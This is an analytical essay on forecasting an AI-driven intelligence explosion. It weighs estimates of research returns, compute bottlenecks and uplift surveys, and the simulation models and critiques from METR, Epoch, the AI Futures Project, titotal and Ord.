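They had more data on productivity in the US economy, with 66 yearly observations, but still could not show statistically that the number of researchers had any effect. Productivity and the number of researchers had grown so closely together that the 66 observations were only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. A forecaster in this position might learn the ratio of λ to β but not the difference between them, which determines how quickly growth accelerates.

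Eth and Davidson (2025) adjust these estimates upwards in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They think that improvements companies make after the main training, such as fine-tuning models or giving them tools, could raise r by up to a factor of two. They suggest that new abilities, which measures of efficiency partly miss, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4, "though with high uncertainty". They also report that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI found values for language models at least as high as for computer vision.

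The adjustments point in a sensible direction, but their sizes are mostly guesses. For instance, the factor for improvements after training comes from what Anthropic called an "informal estimate". In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at 60%. They also draw heavily on the work of Erdil and colleagues, so their figure adds little independent evidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) also find a substantial probability that r is above 1, but they think settling the matter will take experiments because the data are too weak and the models too doubtful.

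### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Suppose a company suddenly has a million AI researchers but no extra chips for testing their ideas. They might make do with fewer experiments by designing them better and trying ideas on small models, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between researchers and compute.

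If σ is above 1, researchers can substitute for compute well enough that the usual condition, r > 1, decides whether growth accelerates. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many researchers there are, and growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. Tadepalli's two conditions don't help here because his model leaves out experimental compute.

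Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies responded to prices. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should respond by buying far more compute per employee.

The baseline version of this calculation uses raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee (2^2.58 ≈ 6). Researchers and compute would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an acceleration.

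The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute. If a company's chips become ten times cheaper but its largest model becomes a hundred times larger, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet wages made up a shrinking share of spending. Companies had kept paying for experiments even as experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, as we would expect if researchers couldn't do without them. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

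So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one counts calculations or experiments. The data are also weak because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes. They warn that this could make the alternative estimate "badly wrong".

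Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Using the wrong ratio does little harm if the actual ratio stayed constant for a decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The baseline estimate of σ is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards. When they calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89, which would imply a bottleneck because it is below 1. These results leave σ unsettled, and until it is settled, an estimate of r above 1 doesn't establish acceleration.

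### The 15% threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available numbers, using an r of 1 and taking the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability from Epoch AI's data. Across models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms), or about 7 points each time it triples. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

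These values fit recent history fairly well. Algorithms that triple in efficiency each year would add about 7 points, and training compute, which has grown four to five times a year since 2010, would add another 9 to 10. The total of about 17 points a year is close to the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which was released 13 months later.

The remaining factor is the effect of capability on research effort, for which Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be:

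1 × effect on research effort × 6.5 > 1

Each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this reckoning, Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the uplift Anthropic's staff have reported. They start from an uplift of 1 in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, because studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in software engineering by then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, staff put their uplift at about four. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well below the 15% threshold. Uplift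 would have had to reach roughly ten to meet it. The comparison is loose because it combines Opus 4.8's score with the uplift reported for Mythos Preview.

The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes how much more people get done, and people are only one input to research. If they account for a third of research spending, as one estimate for model development suggests, weighting by spending shares implies that quadrupling their output multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

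On the other side, the threshold depends heavily on r. The table shows how far it moves with the 6.5 left unchanged.

| Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | 19% |
| 1 (the calibration) | 15% |
| 1.44 (computer vision) | 11% |
| 2.1 (efficiency grows tenfold a year, effort threefold) | 7% |
| 4 (top of Eth and Davidson's range) | 4% |

If r is above about 1.7, an effect of 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the high values of r are hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and the 6.5 were right, the ECI would be rising by about 25 points a year, far faster than it has. Lowering the 6.5 to match the observed pace brings the threshold back up to about 12%.

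The 9% is also an average over models released across more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If uplift had doubled from one to two over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%. But each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The calibration is therefore decent evidence that the loop was too weak over the period as a whole, but much poorer evidence about the latest models.

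### Trials and surveys of uplift

Randomised trials avoid the problem of people misjudging their own productivity. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on code they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The developers believed AI had helped them, and overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

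The tools used in that trial are now well over a year old, and METR has found the trial hard to repeat. A follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, or about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits took 4% less time. The confidence intervals for both groups included a slowdown.

The follow-up probably missed much of the benefit of AI. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR expects that their absence lowered its estimate of the speed-up, according to its statement in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could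 not easily say how long each task took. METR (2026) concluded that its central estimate was "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect on these developers.

Surveys can reach people who won't take part in a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The survey distinguished speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) from value (how much more useful work the person produces with AI). For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but adds almost no value to the project if nobody needed the chart.

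The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on the question's wording. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI progress, and suspects that Anthropic's staff surveys measure something more like speed. That is a good reason to treat the fourfold figure as too high. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also had fewer than 20 respondents, although the one for Mythos Preview had 130.

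METR's own survey has problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know how badly the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their own productivity, reported smaller gains than any other group.

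Respondents' answers about change over time may be more useful than their estimates for a single date. On one question, they put their gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026. If the ECI rose by about 16 points in that year, the multiple grew by just under 3% per point, far below the threshold. But few respondents build frontier AI, and they had to recall the 2025 figure a year later.

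More recent figures from Anthropic are higher. The October 2026 staff estimate of 12 would pass the threshold if the company's best internal model were 16 ECI points above 3.7 Sonnet, and would come to 13% per point if it were 20 points above. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is better evidence than a staff poll because it is based on the models' results, but it doesn't show how much the next improvement will add.

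### What the companies' own figures can show

AI companies publish some measures of how much of their work AI does. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This measures volume, which can rise because AI writes longer code or because engineers take on less important work. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers in making research decisions. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison is closer to what a forecaster needs, because research judgment is one of the skills that could limit the feedback loop, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes when AI makes the decisions.

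Some evidence points the other way. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while humans kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 per 1% increase in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem. They are consistent with AI quickly exhausting the easy improvements, in which case spending more on inference would add little.

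If Naam is right that AI is improving much more slowly at real research than on benchmarks, each ECI point helps research less than the scores suggest, and the feedback loop is further from the threshold than any calculation based on staff enthusiasm would indicate.

The most useful missing number is probably the share of research spending that goes to inference. Cunningham and colleagues show that this share can be used to estimate the effect of capability on research effort without asking anyone about uplift. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more inference imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of spending gives the effect on research effort. The effect would reach the 15% threshold only if inference made up about half of research spending at the 30% value, or all of it at the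 15% value.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1% or less at the beginning of the year, which is negligible, but the statement is equally consistent with a current share of 2% or 50%. One more figure from OpenAI, such as the current share, would remove most of that uncertainty.

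Companies could also measure how far researchers can replace compute. The ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of staff time and compute, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expected little from doubling researchers alone but a lot from doubling both, compute would be the bottleneck, and even a very large uplift would not sustain an acceleration.

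To measure the 15% figure itself, a company could randomly assign some teams an older model and compare the teams' results over several months. If the two models were five ECI points apart, the teams with the newer model would need to do about twice as much research to meet the threshold. This experiment would be difficult to run because the other teams would have to give up the better model, which METR's developers were unwilling to do.

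## Models that simulate a timeline year by year

Forecasters can use the condition r > 1 to work out whether progress would accelerate, but it doesn't give a date. To estimate one, modellers write a program that starts from the present and simulates progress in small time steps.

At each step, the program uses the current compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency to calculate how capable the best AI is. Capability determines what share of research tasks AI can do. That share determines how much faster research goes, and faster research raises algorithmic efficiency for the next step. The program records the date when AI passes each milestone.

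As an invented example, suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks today and will be able to do all of them once effective compute is 10,000 times larger. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points. Without help from AI, effective compute grows tenfold a year because physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow about 3.2-fold. AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, by a factor of 1/(1−α), where α is the share of research tasks that are automated.

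| Year | Automated share at the start | Speed-up of work on algorithms | Growth of effective compute, at that year's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.25 | 13-fold |
| 2 | 43% | 1.7 | 23-fold |
| 3 | 70% | 3.3 | 145-fold |

AI can do every task after about 2.7 years. Without the feedback from automation to research, it would have taken four.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, modellers usually run the program many times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Full automation might require a thousandfold increase in effective compute in one run and a millionfold increase in another. If AI reaches full automation by 2030 in 300 runs out of 1,000, the model's probability of full automation by that date is 30%. This figure covers uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the equations are wrong.

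### The gap between 20% and 100%

Tom Davidson built an early simulation of this kind, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023, and Epoch AI followed with GATE in 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) outlines how both work. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked at OpenAI.

Both models first estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that can do everything, using the human brain as a guide. Ajeya Cotra used the same approach in a 2020 report that gave a median date of 2050. Davidson and Epoch AI added the effect of automation. They split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, then estimated the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of them and one that can do 100%.

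The size of this gap largely sets the speed of the takeoff. In the invented example, the gap is a factor of 10,000 and takes 2.7 years to cross. A gap of 100 would take about 1.5 years, and a gap of a million about 3.9. A smaller gap leaves less distance to cover and lets each gain in effective compute automate more tasks, so research speeds up sooner. Nobody can measure the gap in advance because no AI has crossed it.

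With its original settings, Davidson's model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything, would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim that their model handles the period after full automation well.

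### The AI 2027 timelines model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with several supporting forecasts. One was a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This AI would be as productive as a company's programming staff if the staff were 30 times as large and every programmer were as good as the best one and worked 30 times as fast.

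The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030.

The simpler version of the simulation projected METR's time horizon forward. The horizon started at 15 minutes, measured at an 80% success rate, and doubled every 4.5 months. The forecasters guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, while fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

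They also had to choose the shape of the curve. They gave a little over 40% weight each to a steady exponential and to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The choice matters a great deal, as the table shows for a working year of 2,000 hours. The table leaves out the months they added for making the coder cheap to run and the time they subtracted for AI's help with research.

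| Horizon needed | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months, if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years of work | 103 | 41 |
| Infinite | Never | 45 |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagree about the horizon by a factor of 80, but this changes the date by only eight months on the faster curve, which reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months.

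The authors' preferred version used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. They forecast when AI would reach the top of that benchmark, then estimated how much longer it would take to be able to do the real job.

### The argument over the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the simulation after reading its code. He mainly criticized the faster curve, which reaches infinity at a date that depends only on the length of the initial doubling and the 10% reduction, not on the starting horizon. He cited a Reddit user's test that changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date in the simulation was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

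The authors drew most inputs at random from a range but used exactly 10% in every run. titotal found this baffling because the 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The spread of results therefore left out one of the main sources of uncertainty, even though it looked like a full account.

He also thought the reasons for the curve were weak. The authors had argued, for example, that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, because far more tutorials and examples exist for short tasks than for long ones. The authors had also cited METR's finding that the horizon had recently been doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven. He replied that a recent speed-up could have many explanations, including a switch to a faster exponential or a temporary boost from a new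 training method.

The model's treatment of AI's help with research had a separate problem. When titotal ran that part of the program backwards, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. With the model's speed-up included, the median version of the faster curve didn't match METR's past data at all. The "exponential" curve came closer, but with the speed-up it wasn't really exponential.

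titotal then fitted two curves of his own to METR's data. Both had three adjustable numbers, both grew faster than an exponential, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. This is probably his strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on any mistake in the code. The data were too sparse to choose between these futures, so the forecasters' beliefs had to do it.

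He also found that a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which the authors had shared widely, didn't come from the simulation. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two oldest data points, which made the curve look like a better fit.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph didn't represent a typical run of the model and apologised for it. He dropped an argument for the faster curve, based on the shrinking delay between building a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that it counted against that curve. He accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, and said the write-up should have made clearer that the "exponential" case included AI's help with research. The project paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

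Lifland admitted that the exact shape of the faster curve was "fairly arbitrary" and that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. But he thought some curve of this kind was plausible, particularly at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed much easier to him than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He added that even without such a curve, his latest version gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

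The two also disagreed about what a model is for. titotal wanted evidence that the parts of the model matched the world. Lifland answered that data don't exist for many of the factors that matter, and that leaving those factors out is also a guess. He called the model the "least bad" one available, and said that publishing it at least let other people see and criticise his assumptions. This is a fair reason to publish the model, but it gives readers little reason to believe its dates. The modellers chose the key numbers by judgment, so the simulation shouldn't change the mind of someone who doubts that AI progress will explode.

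Lifland had already revised the model when the critique appeared. The new median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, depending on the forecaster, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 was about 25% to 40%. He said that the size of the research speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable, but that he hadn't had time to examine titotal's objections to it closely.

### The AI Futures Model

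The project published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. It uses one set of formulas for the whole period from the present day to superintelligence, but different skills drive progress at different stages.

The opening stage ends with the Automated Coder, which can replace all of a leading company's programmers. As before, the forecasters guess what time horizon this requires. They then work out how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon and simulate when a company will have that much. Unlike METR's simple extrapolation against the calendar, this model allows for slower growth in compute, which delays the date, and for AI speeding up research, which brings it forward.

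Once AI does all the coding, progress depends increasingly on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding is of limited use to a company without enough chips to run more experiments, but better taste gets more out of every experiment. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

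In the last stage, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. On the way, it becomes at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligent. The authors define a superintelligent AI as one that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. They describe the step from research skill to general ability as very rough.

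The speed of the last stage depends heavily on whether better taste alone can keep shortening the time uplift takes to double. In the model, b is the ratio of each doubling's length to that of the previous one. Rapid improvement in taste lowers b, and ideas getting harder to find raises it. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months with b = 0.7 and about 45 months with b = 1.2.

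The takeoff model published with *AI 2027* instead started with estimates of how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided those times by the expected speedup from AI. If a step would take people four years and AI makes research eight times faster, the step takes six months. That model had a b of about 0.7. In the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's median settings, b is 1.2, so taste alone can't sustain an acceleration. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Takeoffs in the full simulation are faster than b alone implies because compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving.

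### Which numbers are measurements

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the settings come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". METR's tests provide the time horizons of existing models. The estimate of how fast taste will improve draws on how quickly AI systems have gone from below-average to top human performance on various measures. But the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs is a judgment, and so is how far the growth of time horizons will outpace an exponential.

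The second of these has a large effect. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. It moved to 2034 when he switched to a steady exponential and changed nothing else, and back to 2030 when he also assumed the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to have done recently. One reader who set the published model to a steady exponential got 2042.

The forecasters adjust the model's results before giving their own views. With Lifland's settings, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, but he published mid-2032 as his own view, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later.

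Lifland adjusted the takeoff in the opposite direction. The simulation gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and said he didn't trust it much on dates either.

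### Five years from remodelling

With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the faster curve or September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model put it in December 2031, about five years later than the first date and a little over three years later than the second. The AI Futures Project said that changes in the modelling had moved its authors' views more than all the new evidence since April. It broke the five-year difference down as follows.

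| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for various settings | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The authors explicitly link only 0.6 years, all in the top row, to new measurements, which showed that time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than they had expected.

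The two-year delay comes partly from correcting an error in the old model. That model assumed that ideas never get harder to find, so if AI permanently doubled researchers' productivity, software would improve twice as fast for ever. In the growth equation, this means setting β to zero. The authors say they hadn't realised they were making this assumption. The invented example at the start of this section makes the same assumption, which is one reason its takeoff is so quick.

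The old model also contained a bug that made it overestimate how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder. These errors affected the part of the model that titotal had criticised and Lifland had found intuitively reasonable. titotal's specific objection was different, but he was right to be suspicious of that part in general.

An error of this kind affects every run of a simulation, so ten thousand runs with β equal to zero give a precise distribution of dates that are all too early. Modellers can widen the distribution by hand, as Lifland did. In April 2025, his personal median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, while his preferred version of the model gave December 2028. By the end of the year, he considered 2030 more accurate.

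Even so, writing the model's assumptions as formulas was useful because it made it possible to find the error. A forecaster who relied on intuition might have made the same mistake about diminishing returns without anyone noticing.

### Revisions during 2026

The forecasts soon began to move back toward earlier dates. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his, by then early 2032, to mid-2030.

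New data caused part of the change. METR had revised its test suite, and the latest models continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady exponential with a four-month doubling time, that reduction alone accounts for about six months of the total revision of about a year and a half.

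Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reduced the model's reliance on the time horizon in August. They now doubted that any particular horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so they added two other ways of estimating when one will arrive. The first extrapolates the growth of coding uplift, and the second extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI.

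All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the settings for every method and already had rough dates in mind. The AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he chose his uplift settings. The methods also share the rest of the simulation, so an error there would affect all of them.

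The August version made very fast takeoffs less likely by including the training runs that a company usually needs to benefit from a software improvement. Earlier versions applied each improvement immediately. In his first published forecasts, Halstead went further and gave a 25% chance that some unmodelled delay would lengthen the takeoff to at least six months. He also thought the model was overconfident about the Automated Coder, and lowered the probability of its arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

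The August update also clarified that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Its authors had previously been vague about this, and some had been assuming no slowdown while their documentation implied the opposite.

On 10 November, five days after METR released its report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the METR report the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm. Zvi thinks many forecasters were late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

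The April 2025 model left out diminishing returns and had a bug, and correcting such errors moved its predicted date years later. The researcher's arrival in 2027 would therefore not vindicate that model. The recent forecasts are early mainly because AI progress has been faster than the authors expected in December. These forecasts may still be too early if Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research.

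### Simpler models

A model with dozens of settings is hard to check, and a much smaller one can sometimes work nearly as well. The August update includes a forecast of the Automated Coder's arrival that needs only three numbers. It takes the current coding uplift, subtracts 1 to leave the benefit that AI adds, and assumes this benefit keeps doubling at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

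Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The benefit therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

Anyone can check how much each guess matters:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the benefit | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
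|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's follow-up trial, as about the lowest plausible value. So even if AI was barely helping programmers in August 2026, the date moves by only two years. This holds only if the benefit keeps doubling every five months, and the evidence for that comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys. Kokotajlo argues that people who always exaggerate their uplift by the same amount would still report its growth correctly. But if enthusiasm for AI at the company has been rising, the surveys would overstate how fast uplift is growing.

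The simple model leaves out the way automation speeds up research and changes in the growth of compute. The AI Futures Project found that it gave results similar to the full simulation's, at least for the Automated Coder. The simple model can't forecast the takeoff that follows.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, took a similar approach to the automation of AI research in early 2026. He cut the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight and made deliberately conservative assumptions, leaving out both fully automated coding and superhuman research taste. His median date for automating 99% of AI research was still late 2032. The result is useful because the parts he removed depend most on guesswork. Without them, the model gives a later date, but not one many decades away.

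Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation starts at full automation, when AI can do all AI research, and estimates how much progress would follow from better software alone. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' progress in the same time at about 20%. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including the part that came from additional chips. At 15 ECI points a year, three years' progress is 45 points, more than two and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

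These probabilities are hard to compare with Lifland's 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder, because nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress separate those two milestones, and because the Automated Coder comes before Davidson and Houlden's starting point. The methods also differ. Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on how quickly AI has become cheaper for the same performance, and convert the gains into additional researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit and prefers to estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves. There is better past data on efficiency than on taste, but a company with limited chips may gain more from choosing better experiments than from adding a million researchers who have to wait to run theirs.

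## How a simplified model can mislead

Every takeoff model leaves out most of the world. That is usually a strength, because a model as complicated as an AI company would be as hard to understand as the company itself. A simplification misleads when the result depends on it and the world doesn't work that way.

### The form of the equation

Most growth equations for takeoff raise A, the level of algorithmic efficiency, to some power. The choice is convenient because one adjustable exponent covers fading, exponential and accelerating growth. But it has a side effect, which Ord examined in August 2026. If the speed of improvement is a power of A, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity on a particular date. Other equations also grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. His main example is:

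dA/dt = A · log A

The growth rate here is log A, which keeps rising as A grows, but slowly. The value of A is squared at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, but it is finite on every date.

Such an equation could describe a community of AI researchers who learn a little from one another. If there are A researchers and each one's output grows with log A, their total output grows with A · log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that few equations lie between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth out of that range.

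We may not be able to tell from early data which equation is right. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Suppose we replace A^0.39 with 1 + 0.39 · ln A, where ln is the natural logarithm and A starts at 1. This is the A · log A equation on a different scale. Both versions start with the same growth rate and elasticity.

| Efficiency relative to the start | Months, power law | Months, logarithm |
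|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 times | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 370 times | 17 | 23 |
| 1 million times | 19 | 35 |
| 1 trillion times | 19 | 47 |
| Infinite | 19 | Never |

After two doublings, the curves are only about eight days apart, far too close for current measurements of AI progress to distinguish. But progress becomes ten times faster after 17 months with the power law and after 44 months with the logarithm.

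Ord explains why local data can't show whether A will reach infinity in a finite time. The time A takes to grow by a small step is the size of the step divided by A's growth rate at that level. A reaches infinity in a finite time if these times add up to a finite total over all the steps, and measurements of the lowest steps don't determine that total. An elasticity above 1 is therefore only limited evidence that an explosion is under way.

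### The time between generations

These equations treat progress as continuous, but AI often improves in jumps. A company usually has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and thinks forecasters have neglected it.

He illustrates its importance with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI researchers who run on those computers take over. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year:

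2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every generation took two years, only two would fit, and speed would stay finite however large the improvements. For example, if each generation were a million times faster than the one before, computers would be a trillion times faster after four years.

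Ord proves that when progress comes in generations, A reaches infinity on a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. For instance, generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity.

In practice, generation times probably have a minimum. Suppose they can't fall below three months, roughly the length of a large training run today. Solomonoff's series then becomes 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, 3 months and so on. After four years, computers are 32 times faster, and from then on they get 16 times faster every year. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to look somewhat like this, with growth that accelerates while AI shortens the generation time, then becomes a fast but steady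 exponential, and finally plateaus.

Modellers can reply that their conclusions never depended on growth reaching infinity, and Ord agrees that a curve that fits only briefly may still cover an enormous range of capability. In the example with the three-month minimum, Solomonoff's original series is exactly right for the first three years and nine months.

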